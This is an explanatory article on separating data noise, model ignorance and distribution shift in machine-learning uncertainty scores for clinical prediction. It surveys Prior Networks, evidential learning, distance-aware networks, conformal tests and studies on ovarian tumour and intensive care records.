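The distributional score is about 40 times as high for the flat output as for the sharp ones. But most of the flat output's uncertainty still counts as data noise, as patient B's did.

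The model term appears when there are several Prior Networks. Suppose two equally credible networks return (8, 2) and (2, 8) for the same patient. Their average predictions are 0.8 and 0.2, which average to 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. After rounding, 0.66 bits is data noise, 0.07 bits is distributional and 0.28 bits is model ignorance. Malinin and Gales used only one network in their experiments, which saved computation but removed the model term.

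The distributional score is one part of the total uncertainty, so it cannot exceed that total. If a Prior Network gave patient C an average of 0.98, the score could be at most 0.14 bits, however low the precision. It can be high enough to flag the patient clearly only if training has also moved the average back towards 0.5. The precision itself can be low whatever the average. Another score, the differential entropy, measures the spread of the Dirichlet directly, but it is highest for the flat Dirichlet, whose average is 0.5. With an average of 0.98, it would always be lower than for the familiar but noisy (50, 50) case.

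### When noisy patients look unfamiliar

The original training method could produce a network that rated noisy but familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to images of handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and measured how well the network's uncertainty scores separated these digits from letters of other alphabets. Differential entropy separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. The distributional score from the three-way split had an AUROC of 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means it usually rated the noisy digits as more unfamiliar than the letters.

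Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced this kind of failure to the loss. Suppose half of the patients with a certain blurred X-ray have the disease. Training then gives the network a target of (101, 1) for one half and (1, 101) for the other. KL divergence is not symmetrical, and the direction they had used in 2018 heavily penalises a network for leaving out either target. The best compromise is about (0.21, 0.21), which puts almost all its probability near 0 and 1. Its distributional score is 0.66 bits, more than twice the 0.28 bits of a flat output. This concentration at the two ends also makes its differential entropy low, which would explain why that measure still worked on the noisy digits.

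Reversing the direction of the divergence solves the problem. The best compromise is then the average of the two targets, (51, 51), with a distributional score of 0.007 bits. Reversing the loss also reduced the error rate on a standard set of everyday photographs from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. The fix matters in medicine because familiar but ambiguous cases are common.

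### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning also outputs a Dirichlet, but it usually needs no OOD training data. Ulmer and colleagues trace the name to work by Sensoy and colleagues in 2018. In that version, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each diagnosis, and adding 1 to each amount gives the Dirichlet's parameters. With two diagnoses, the uncertainty score is 2 divided by the precision. Evidence of 8 for disease and 0 against it gives parameters of (9, 1), a disease probability of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2. No evidence for either gives (1, 1), a probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1.

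The training loss has two parts, an error term that compares the prediction with the true diagnosis and a penalty for moving away from the flat Dirichlet. Developers hope the model will produce evidence for familiar patterns and little for unfamiliar patients. But no unfamiliar patients appear in training, so nothing in the loss enforces low evidence for them.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that training with the usual losses doesn't produce scores that reliably reflect the model's ignorance. The error term by itself rewards complete certainty about the probability. For a patient who has the disease, a fixed prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The flat Dirichlet also averages 0.5, but its squared error, averaged over all its probabilities, is 0.33. The network can therefore always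 reduce its loss by concentrating its distribution on one probability, even after a single case.

The penalty counteracts this, but the developer chooses its weight. Bengs and colleagues simulated coin tosses to find the best possible output at different weights. With a very small weight, that output showed no uncertainty about the coin after only ten tosses. With a weight of 10, it still had about half of the maximum entropy after 100,000 tosses. A fair coin and a coin that landed heads 5% of the time gave much the same scores, so the weight and the number of tosses mattered far more than the coin's bias. The proofs cover weights that are too small or too large, but do not rule out a suitable range in between.

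A year later, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extended the result to two broad classes of loss, which do not quite cover every case. For example, under both (50, 50) and (1, 1), half of such patients are expected to have the disease. Each patient has only one outcome, and the chance of that outcome is the same under both beliefs, so the expected loss of any given output is the same too. Minimising the loss therefore does not train a network to report the two beliefs differently. Bengs and colleagues concluded that measuring model ignorance requires a prior, as in Bayesian methods.

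Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that training pushes the output of many of these networks towards a Dirichlet distribution whose precision depends on the developer's settings and not on the number of training cases. A disease with 30 training cases and one with 30,000 therefore have the same target precision. They concluded that the methods work as detectors of unfamiliar cases and do well in such tests despite measuring uncertainty poorly. To bring back model uncertainty, they propose training several networks on resampled data and then training one evidential network to imitate them, which takes more computation.

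Later papers mostly accept the proofs but disagree about what follows from them. According to *Can we trust our models?* (2026), the proofs have led to a general view that evidential learning is unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to web searches, describes it as a useful rule of thumb. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the method by relabelling its score. They argue that the score represents distributional uncertainty because an evidential network has only one set of weights, and they accept that the score does not fall to zero with unlimited data.

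Relabelling the score as a measure of unfamiliarity answers part of the objection, because unfamiliarity need not depend on the number of training cases the way model ignorance does. But the new label doesn't make the network produce low evidence for patient C. A developer can still use the score as an alarm if tests show that it rises for the kinds of unfamiliar patients the hospital expects, but a low score doesn't prove that the training data included many similar patients.

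### Density and distance

Other methods measure how closely a patient resembles the training data without using the predicted probabilities. A density model estimates how common each combination of inputs was in the training data, and the hospital flags patients whose combination was rare. This works well with a few measurements, but Blattmann and colleagues note that density models built from deep networks can rate unfamiliar inputs as highly likely.

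One reason is that a record with many measurements can have high density and still be atypical. Suppose a record has 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve. A record with exactly the average value for every measurement has the highest possible density, but no real patient looks like that. A check for low density would not flag this record.

Distance methods measure how far a patient is from the training cases. The simplest use the distance to the nearest few cases. Another common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, measures distance from the average and accounts for how measurements vary together. For example, if systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8, one patient might be 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, and another 1.5 above on systolic and 1.5 below on diastolic. Neither patient has an unusual value on either measurement, but the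 Mahalanobis distance is 1.6 for the first and 4.7 for the second. If the pressures follow a bell curve, about 29% of people are at least as far from the average as the first patient, but only about 1 in 77,000 are as far as the second.

Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring the distance between images, because moving the patient a centimetre changes thousands of them. Developers therefore usually measure density or distance using a network's internal features, the summary of the image it has learned for its task. Posterior Networks, which Ulmer and colleagues describe in their survey, combine feature density with a Dirichlet output. For each diagnosis, they multiply the number of training cases by the density of the patient's features among those cases, then add 1. With 1,000 cases of each diagnosis and a density of 0.05 for both, the output is (51, 51). If both densities are near zero,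 the output is close to (1, 1).

Features also have a drawback called feature collapse, in which a network can discard anything that doesn't help it make its diagnosis. If it has learned to detect only white patches in the lower lung, a child's X-ray and an adult's may have nearly identical features, and every distance calculated from them will be small. Ulmer and colleagues also cite evidence that networks recognise unfamiliar images by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones. A network could therefore treat an X-ray as familiar if it shows a typical pneumonia next to an unknown type of implant.

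### Distance-aware networks

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent feature collapse and to make each prediction account for the input's distance from the training data. It changes an ordinary network in two places.

The hidden layers have to preserve distances between patients. Each layer adds a correction to its input, and spectral normalisation limits how strongly that correction can vary from one patient to another. With a limit of 0.5, a layer can at most halve the difference between two patients or increase it by half, so two different X-rays can't end up with identical features. The guarantee weakens with depth, because ten such layers could shrink a difference to about a thousandth of its size.

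The final layer is a Gaussian process, a model in which each training case affects predictions for similar patients but barely affects distant ones. In a simple version with one training case, its influence at distance d is k = exp(−d²/2). If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the variance of the prediction is 1 − k²/1.1. Suppose the training case had log-odds of 3.9 (a probability of 0.98) and the prior probability is 0.5.

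| Distance from the training case | Variance | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 | almost 1 | 0.51 |

A patient far from all training cases gets a wide variance and a prediction close to the prior. Patient C's prediction should behave this way, but the five networks continued the line to 0.98. The variance depends only on distances and a fixed noise level, so conflicting diagnoses among nearby training cases do not increase it. Blattmann and colleagues varied noise and the number of cases independently in artificial data. SNGP's variance closely followed the scarcity of data and hardly responded to noise.

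SNGP needs only one network, but its distance measure has to reflect medically relevant differences between patients. Layers that preserve every difference between images also preserve irrelevant ones, such as differences in the text that a machine prints in the corner.

### Conformal tests

A distance of 4.7 means little until someone decides how large a distance is unusual. Conformal tests set that limit by comparison with past patients:

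1. Set aside some patients whom the developers did not use for training, and give each one a strangeness score, such as the distance to the nearest training cases.
2. Calculate the same score for the new patient.
3. Count the past patients who are at least as strange, add 1, and divide by the number of past patients plus 1.

A conformal test compares a new patient with past patients and produces a p-value. If 4 of 999 past patients are at least as unusual as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005, because the new patient is counted too. A hospital that flags patients with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of familiar patients on average. COMPOSER, a system that predicts sepsis, uses a conformal test to withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients.

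The 5% limit relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the past and new patients is equally probable. The new patient's strangeness is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, however the data are distributed. Random sampling from one stable population satisfies the assumption. A low p-value is evidence against it, so the test can reveal unfamiliar patients. But exchangeability can also fail because hourly records from one patient resemble each other more than records from different patients, or because the mix of illnesses changes with the seasons.

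The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the test detects patients unlike the training data. It would hold even if the strangeness score were a random number, and the test would then flag patient C no more often than anyone else. The limit is also an average over all patients. If one patient in ten is pregnant, the test could flag 32% of pregnant patients and 2% of the others, and still flag 5% overall.

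Conformal methods are better known for producing prediction sets, such as a list of diagnoses that contains the correct one for 90% of patients. That guarantee also depends on exchangeability, so it doesn't cover patient C. A long list doesn't show why the model is uncertain. According to *probly* (2026), conformal prediction can't clearly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### One patient or a whole batch

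All the detectors above score one patient at a time, so a clinician can check the score before acting on that patient's prediction. Detecting a small change that affects every patient requires a test on a batch of patients. Suppose a laboratory's new equipment reads blood sodium 2 mmol/L too high, and sodium normally varies between patients with a standard deviation of 4 mmol/L. That shift is half a standard deviation, which is too small to detect in one patient. The average of 200 patients has a standard deviation of only about 0.28 mmol/L, so the same shift moves it by about seven standard deviations.

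A hospital can also combine conformal tests over a batch of patients. At a limit of 5%, it expects about 10 alarms among 200 familiar patients, and 20 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Batches can also reveal label shift. In the earlier example, X-rays with the finding would fall from about 240 to 170 per thousand, far more than chance would explain.

A batch test may miss one child among 200 adults, because a single record barely changes the average. It also can't run until the hospital has collected the batch, and by then clinicians may have acted on some of the predictions. With very large batches, the test detects differences too small to matter. In 100,000 patients, it would easily detect an error of 0.05 mmol/L in sodium, although an error that small would not affect anyone's care.

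Neither approach detects a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The hospital has to find that kind of shift by comparing predictions with outcomes. If a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of death and 100 of them die instead of about 200, the model needs updating, even if all the patients resembled those in its training data.

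## Are the three kinds of uncertainty truly distinct?

Noise, ignorance and shift are different problems with different remedies, but researchers disagree about whether they are three kinds of uncertainty. Some count distribution shift as epistemic uncertainty (model ignorance), because more data would reduce it. Others treat it as a separate kind that needs its own model of the inputs. Still others would replace these terms with quantities defined by the decision at hand. In practice, a score named after one kind of uncertainty often responds to another.

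### Is distribution shift a form of model ignorance?

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce, and distribution shift seems to fit. When a hospital installs a new scanner, the model lacks experience with the new images, but the patients are no more random than before. Training on enough of the new images would solve the problem. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) therefore lists distributional uncertainty as one of five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The other four are a type of model that cannot express the true relationship in the data, systematic errors from how a model learns from limited data, the particular sample of patients, and the randomness of training.

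However, the extra data have to come from the conditions in which the model will be used. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, also class shift as epistemic, but point out that this uncertainty does not disappear as the original training set grows. Another 100,000 X-rays from the old scanner would teach the model more about rare diseases but nothing about the new scanner, while a few hundred from the new scanner might be enough for it to adapt.

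Even if shift is classed as epistemic, an epistemic score may not detect it. Haußmann and colleagues note that this depends on the method. Patient C was unlike anyone in the training data, but all five models predicted a 98% risk, so the epistemic score was zero.

Jiménez and colleagues found a similar failure on familiar data. They trained a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillated rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and was smooth on the right, with a lot of noise. The networks missed the oscillations because of regularisation, which developers use to stop a network memorising its data. They all made much the same error, so the epistemic score stayed low and the error appeared as noise. In the same way, if every blood pressure network is wrong by 10 mmHg for a group whose true noise variance is 25, the networks will learn a variance of 25 + 10² = 125.

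The first position is therefore reasonable as a statement about remedies, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital assumes that the usual epistemic score covers distribution shift.

### Does unfamiliarity need its own measure?

Malinin and Gales gave distributional uncertainty its own term in their three-way formula. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, go further and argue for a separate model of the inputs. Aleatoric and epistemic scores both describe what the outcome might be for a given X-ray. Neither asks whether the X-ray is of a kind the model can handle. Aldomà and colleagues call this missing part domain uncertainty, and represent it by p(x | D), the density of input x given the training data D. Multiplying it by the model's prediction gives the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes:

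p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

One of their arguments is that disagreement between networks can add only a limited amount to the total entropy. In an ensemble of M networks, the limit is log₂ M bits, which is 2.32 bits for five networks. For a yes/no diagnosis, it is at most 1 bit, however many networks there are. A slightly unfamiliar image and a completely unfamiliar one can therefore get similar disagreement scores.

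They also trained five networks on everyday photographs and tested them on a mixture of 80% similar photographs and 20% pictures of house numbers. They removed the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. The epistemic score worked worst, behind the aleatoric score and the probability of the top class. The joint distribution worked best, but they computed it with the true density of the inputs, which nobody has in practice, so the result shows only how useful a perfect density model would be.

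Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that density is hard to model for images, and that the source of the uncertainty cannot be determined from the joint distribution. Suppose a typical patient has a density of 0.10 and a top diagnosis with a probability of 0.5, while another patient has a density of 0.05 and a diagnosis with a probability of 1. Multiplying density by probability gives 0.05 for both, although the first patient may need another test and the second may need a clinician to check whether the model applies. The hospital would have to look at density and diagnosis probability separately.

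A density model also misses a pure concept shift, which leaves the inputs unchanged. The second position adds a measure of unfamiliar inputs, which is compatible with the first position. A hospital can treat unfamiliarity as a form of ignorance and still use a separate check to detect it.

### Why the border moves

Suppose 200 patients have identical records, and half of them will develop a complication. The best possible prediction from these records is a 50% risk for everyone, which leaves 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty (data noise), the kind usually called irreducible. Now suppose a laboratory value that nobody has measured divides the patients into two equal groups, with risks of 90% and 10%. Measuring it lowers each patient's uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a reduction of more than half, without adding any training patients.

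Mutual information, the usual score for epistemic uncertainty, would not have shown that the test was worth ordering. Models that have learned the true frequency all predict a probability of 0.5 before the test, so the score is zero. Reducible uncertainty is therefore different from disagreement among models, although researchers call both epistemic.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) describes the same problem for a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. At any fixed moment, the missing information limits every prediction, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. Over the whole conversation, the chatbot could still ask for that information, so the uncertainty looks epistemic. A clinician deciding whether to order a test is in the same position. The article follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in concluding that modellers use the label to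 tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

The border between data noise and model ignorance also depends on which models the developer considers. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship keeps making errors however much data is added. Some researchers call this leftover error aleatoric (data noise), because even the best straight line has it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider it epistemic (model ignorance), because the developer could choose a more flexible model. Two teams could therefore report different amounts of data noise for the same patient without either making a mistake.

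Haußmann and colleagues think that randomness does not always depend on the model. A die roll is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion, but under standard quantum mechanics radioactive decay is random for any model. The formulas count both as noise, so an aleatoric score cannot show whether a better test could exist.

### Should the decision define the uncertainty?

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers want to measure. People use them for a model's uncertainty, for how far new data would reduce it, for the model's accuracy and for the spread of real outcomes. Their alternative starts with a decision, for which someone lists the possible actions and assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome. The uncertainty is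 the expected loss of the best action. This equals the variance if the loss is squared error and the entropy if it is the logarithmic loss for probabilities.

A treatment decision leads to a different measure. Suppose treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, failing to treat a sick patient has a loss of 9, and treating a sick patient or not treating a healthy one has no loss.

| Risk of disease | Expected loss if treated | Expected loss if untreated | Uncertainty for this decision | Entropy |
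|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 bits |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

Entropy is highest at a risk of 50%, but this decision is hardest at 10%, where treating and waiting are equally costly.

The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which new information would lower the expected loss. Suppose a test would change the estimate for the patient with a 50% risk to either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. Entropy would fall by 0.28 bits on average, but the clinician would treat the patient either way, so the expected loss would stay at 0.50. Suppose another test, for the patient with a 10% risk, has a five in six chance of lowering the estimate to 2% and a one in six chance of raising it to 50%. Entropy would fall by only 0.18 bits on average, but the expected loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.23. A hospital that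 can afford only one test should give it to the patient with the 10% risk, even though the other test reduces entropy more.

In this framework, how much of the uncertainty is reducible also depends on how people will collect the data. Uncertainty about images from a new scanner is reducible if the developers plan to collect such images, and largely irreducible if they plan to keep using the old scanner. This gives the hospital a practical answer without settling whether shift is epistemic.

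The approach needs someone to specify the losses, which Bickford Smith and colleagues admit can be hard. Patients may also disagree about the losses, so a developer could not provide one score for every use. Estimating the value of new data is also difficult, because the usual method is to simulate those data with the model. For patient C, the simulation would rely on the same mistaken prediction that caused the problem. The researchers warn that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model, and they call for checks against external data. The decision-based approach is therefore better suited to choosing a test or treatment than to detecting an unfamiliar patient.

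### Is mutual information a good measure of ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that a good measure should have and showed that mutual information lacks several of them. One is that the measure should be highest under complete ignorance. If a model treats every probability of disease from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as the flat Dirichlet does, mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If the model has narrowed the probability to two equally likely values, 0 and 1, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, even though the model has ruled out every value in between. Wimmer and colleagues concluded that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

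They also objected that the score depends on where the predictions fall between 0 and 1, not only on how far apart they are. If two models predict 0.4 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they predict 0.79 and 0.99, the gap is the same but the mutual information is 0.09 bits.

Finally, they objected to adding the noise and epistemic parts together. For a yes/no outcome, total uncertainty cannot exceed 1 bit. If complete ignorance counted as 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, as they think it should, the noise part would have to be zero, even if the outcome were as random as a coin toss. Subtracting the epistemic part from the total would then give at best a lower bound on the noise.

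Defenders reply that mutual information measures something different, namely how much the patient's outcome would teach the developers about which model is right. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* makes this defense. A single outcome shows which model is right if the only possible probabilities are 0 and 1, so a high score makes sense, but it shows little if every probability is possible. The same reasoning explains the other example, because an outcome predicted for 21% of patients under one model and 1% under another is strong evidence for the first model when it occurs.

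Bickford Smith and colleagues partly agree with both sides. In simple problems with exact answers, they found that mutual information was often a poor estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall, but a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. In their tests, choosing training data by mutual information also gave more useful data than choosing it by total entropy. This supports using mutual information to decide which patients to add to a training set, but not to show a clinician how far the model's uncertainty could still fall.

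One proposed replacement for mutual information compares the models with each other instead of with their average. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) reports that this measure is never lower than mutual information. It also has no upper limit. For two models that predict 0.01 and 0.99, mutual information is 0.92 bits and the new measure is 3.2 bits. But the new measure is also higher when the probability is known to be either 0 or 1 than when nothing is known about it, so the first objection remains.

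### How the scores become entangled

Even a defensible definition can produce scores that don't behave as separate measures, a problem known as entanglement. One cause is that networks produce log-odds and then convert them into probabilities along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If two models differ from a central estimate by plus and minus 0.5 in log-odds, their probabilities are further apart when that estimate is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%.

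| Central risk | Range of predictions | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.96 bits | 0.044 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.30 bits | 0.009 bits |

The models disagree equally in log-odds for both patients, but the first patient's epistemic score is about five times as high, and their aleatoric score is also higher. If the disagreement in log-odds is similar for all patients, both scores peak at predicted probabilities near 0.5 and rank patients in much the same order.

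A second cause is that the aleatoric score comes from the same imperfect models as the epistemic one. A model trained on few patients with a disease can't reliably estimate how random that disease's outcomes are. Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret entanglement as this kind of estimation error, which should shrink as data accumulate, though for rare diseases there may never be enough data.

For a binary outcome, the aleatoric and epistemic scores can total at most 1 bit, so a high aleatoric score can hide model ignorance. If every model predicts exactly 0.5, the aleatoric score is 1 bit and the epistemic score must be zero, however few patients the models were trained on.

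The division also depends on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both methods they used. A deep ensemble assigned the increase to both the aleatoric and epistemic parts, while a Laplace approximation, which draws models from a bell curve around one trained network, assigned nearly all of it to the epistemic part. If a hospital switched methods, the apparent cause of the uncertainty in a patient's prediction could therefore change even if the patient's condition and data stayed the same.

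### Why disagreement can shrink in large networks

Disagreement can also fall because a network gets larger, which *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. The clearest case is an ensemble whose members are also ensembles. If single networks' predictions for a patient vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 16 such networks vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05. A developer who compared these averages would find little disagreement because averaging hides most of the disagreement between single networks.

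The paper demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on everyday photographs. As the groups became fewer and larger, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12, the mutual information between them fell and became somewhat worse at detecting pictures of house numbers.

Wide networks showed a similar pattern. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, but accuracy stayed about the same. The proposed explanation is that a wide network contains many partial solutions and averages them internally. Extracting ten smaller networks from a single wide one recovered much of the missing disagreement, which supports this explanation, but others are possible.

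A lower score did not always mean worse detection. As the digit networks became wider, their scores shrank, but the ranking of the images was preserved, so the networks became slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing. Using a fixed threshold is the more immediate danger. If a hospital sends patients with an epistemic score above 0.1 bits to a specialist and then installs a larger version of the model, it may refer far fewer patients even if the new version is no more accurate.

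### How can anyone test the separation?

Nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty for a patient, so researchers test the scores indirectly. One approach is to evaluate each score on the task it should do best. An epistemic score should detect unfamiliar images, and an aleatoric score should identify images on which human annotators disagree.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) was the largest early comparison of this kind, covering 19 methods. Twelve of them could split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic scores. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the two scores had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means they rank the images identically. According to ICLR Blogposts, each score did about as well on the other's task as on its own.

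The most promising pair in the benchmark was the Mahalanobis distance and the score of an ordinary network, a pair that did not come from a formula. Their rank correlation was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of altered images and had no relation to annotator disagreement. But Mucsányi and colleagues had trained this detector on the same kind and strength of alteration used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the alterations stronger.

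A high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic scores does not by itself prove that the separation failed, because difficult cases may also be rare. If a disease is both hard to see on X-rays and uncommon in the training data, both scores should be high. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this overlap could account for a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet. Their estimate may be too low, because it relied on annotator disagreement and the models' own epistemic scores, and errors in either would usually weaken the correlation.

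A better test changes one source of uncertainty and holds the other constant. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which they revised in 2026, use two such experiments:

1. Train the model on increasing shares of the data, from 1% to 100%. The epistemic score should fall and the aleatoric score should stay the same.
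2. Replace increasing shares of the training labels with random ones. The aleatoric score should rise and the epistemic score should stay about the same.

Each score has to track its own source of uncertainty and stay the same when the other source changes. Testing only the first condition is not enough, because total uncertainty falls with more data and rises with more noise, so using it for both scores would pass both tests without separating the two sources. De Jong and colleagues combine the results into an error measure that is 0 for perfect separation. Using total uncertainty for both scores would give an error of 0.5 if it tracked both sources perfectly.

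Across four datasets, deep ensembles with the entropy split had an average error of 0.43, only slightly better than that. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did better, with an error of 0.25. Its epistemic score responded to the amount of data and hardly at all to label noise. Its aleatoric score followed label noise, but it was also strongly correlated with the effect of adding data (0.95, where the ideal is 0). The epistemic score was therefore usable in that setting, but a change in the aleatoric score could have come from either label noise or the amount of data. The replacement measure that compares models with each other did worse, because its epistemic score also rose with label noise.

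Training also affects the outcome. De Jong and colleagues compared an ensemble trained from scratch with one whose networks all started from the same pretrained weights. The error was 0.33 for the ensemble trained from scratch and 0.55 for the pretrained one. The 2024 benchmark used pretrained networks, so this could explain part of its high correlation on ImageNet. The result also supports the earlier concern about medical imaging ensembles that start from shared pretrained weights.

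In similar earlier experiments, Wimmer and colleagues found that the aleatoric score fell as the training set grew in three out of four cases. De Jong and colleagues usually found that it rose. They had trained for longer on the smaller datasets, which may have led the networks to memorise the examples and underestimate the noise. The disagreement shows how much the result depends on training details unrelated to the patients.

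These experiments test averages over a whole dataset, and de Jong and colleagues caution that a good average does not guarantee a correct split for each case. The experiments also leave out distribution shift. A researcher could test the model on images from a new scanner, but would first have to decide which score should rise. If shift is a form of model ignorance, the epistemic score should rise. If it is a separate kind of uncertainty, only the unfamiliarity score should. An experiment can show which score detects the new scanner, but not which definition to use.

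## Does the separation work on tabular patient records?

Five networks trained on the same table of patient records can agree about a patient even when another reasonable model would give a very different risk. Barreñada and colleagues measured how large this disagreement can be, using records of women with an ovarian tumour. Their models estimated the probability that the tumour was cancerous, which helps a doctor decide whether to refer the woman to a specialist cancer surgeon.

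### How far apart are equally good models?

The study started with the records of 1,122 women who had surgery at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The researchers set aside 100 of them as test patients and generated large synthetic training sets that imitated real records. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, tumour size, the proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the ultrasound showed small projections with blood flow.

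They then varied the choices that a development team normally makes once. They used 33 ways of building the model, including random forests and boosted trees, six ways of defining the measurements and handling missing values, and training patients from three hospitals (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), for a total of 594 combinations. For each training set size, they trained every combination on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models. Every model predicted a risk for the same 100 women.

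For each woman, the researchers calculated the 95% range, which is the gap between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of her predicted risks. They also calculated decision uncertainty, using a common referral threshold of 10%. If 30% of the models put a woman's risk below the threshold and 70% put it above, her decision uncertainty is 30%. The maximum decision uncertainty is 50%.

When only the random training sample varied, the average 95% range was 0.22 with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. Decision uncertainty fell from 6% to 1%. When the modelling choices, measurements and hospital varied too, the average range was still 0.39 with 10,000 patients, and one woman's range was 0.99. Decision uncertainty fell only from 12% with 400 patients to 11% with 10,000. At 11%, two models picked at random would make different referral decisions for between 11% and 20% of the women.

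The usual performance measures did not reveal this. The average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 whether or not the modelling choices varied. Models can rank a group of patients about equally well and still disagree about where an individual patient ranks.

If an ensemble varies only its random seed, its members share the same patients, predictors, definitions and hospital, so their disagreement cannot reflect any of the choices that produced most of the 0.39. Logistic regression is the extreme case because it has a single best fit to a given dataset. Refitting it with another seed returns the same risks and an epistemic (model ignorance) score of zero for every woman. Neural networks do vary with the seed, but a low score shows only that one way of building the model gives stable predictions. Training each member on a different random sample of patients would also capture sampling uncertainty, which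 accounted for a range of just 0.04 with 10,000 patients.

The 0.39 reflects distribution shift as well as model ignorance, because the test patients all came from Leuven, while many of the models were trained on data from patients in Rome or Malmö. A team with plenty of local data would face less uncertainty. Cancer was also common among the test patients, at 37%, which widens the ranges. But every model used the same six predictors, and Barreñada and colleagues think their study probably underestimates the full uncertainty. They still consider such models worth using if decisions based on them improve results for patients as a group.

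### Can the scores find unfamiliar intensive care patients?

An epistemic score that misses much of the disagreement between possible models could still be useful for flagging unfamiliar patients. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) reports an early test of this on intensive care records. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. The data came from MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at many US hospitals. About 13% of the patients in each database died.

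The researchers turned each stay into one row of 588 values by calculating six statistics for each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, over seven parts of the 48 hours. They compared single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, several kinds of ensemble and other Bayesian networks. They also included two simple models of the inputs: an autoencoder, which compresses a record and checks how well the record can be rebuilt, and probabilistic principal component analysis, a density model. Most of the networks predicted death well, with an AUROC of about 0.85.

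The experiments created three kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) case:

- **Corrupted values.** The researchers multiplied one value by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, as a faulty device or a wrong unit might do.
- **Unseen patient groups.** They removed a group from the training data, such as emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy, and brought it back for testing.
- **Another database.** They trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, and the reverse.

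For most of the networks, the uncertainty score fell as the corruption got worse, when it should have risen. Their AUROC for separating corrupted from normal records dropped well below 0.5, so a record with a value 10,000 times too large tended to get a lower uncertainty score than an ordinary one. This happened with total entropy and with measures of disagreement, including mutual information. The autoencoder and the density model got better at detecting corrupted records as the errors grew.

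Two kinds of neural model also resisted the failure. One was an anchored ensemble, in which training pulls each network towards a different random set of weights to keep the networks diverse. The other was Bayes by Backprop, a form of variational inference, but its AUROC for predicting death was only about 0.6, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect its uncertainty came from a poor fit.

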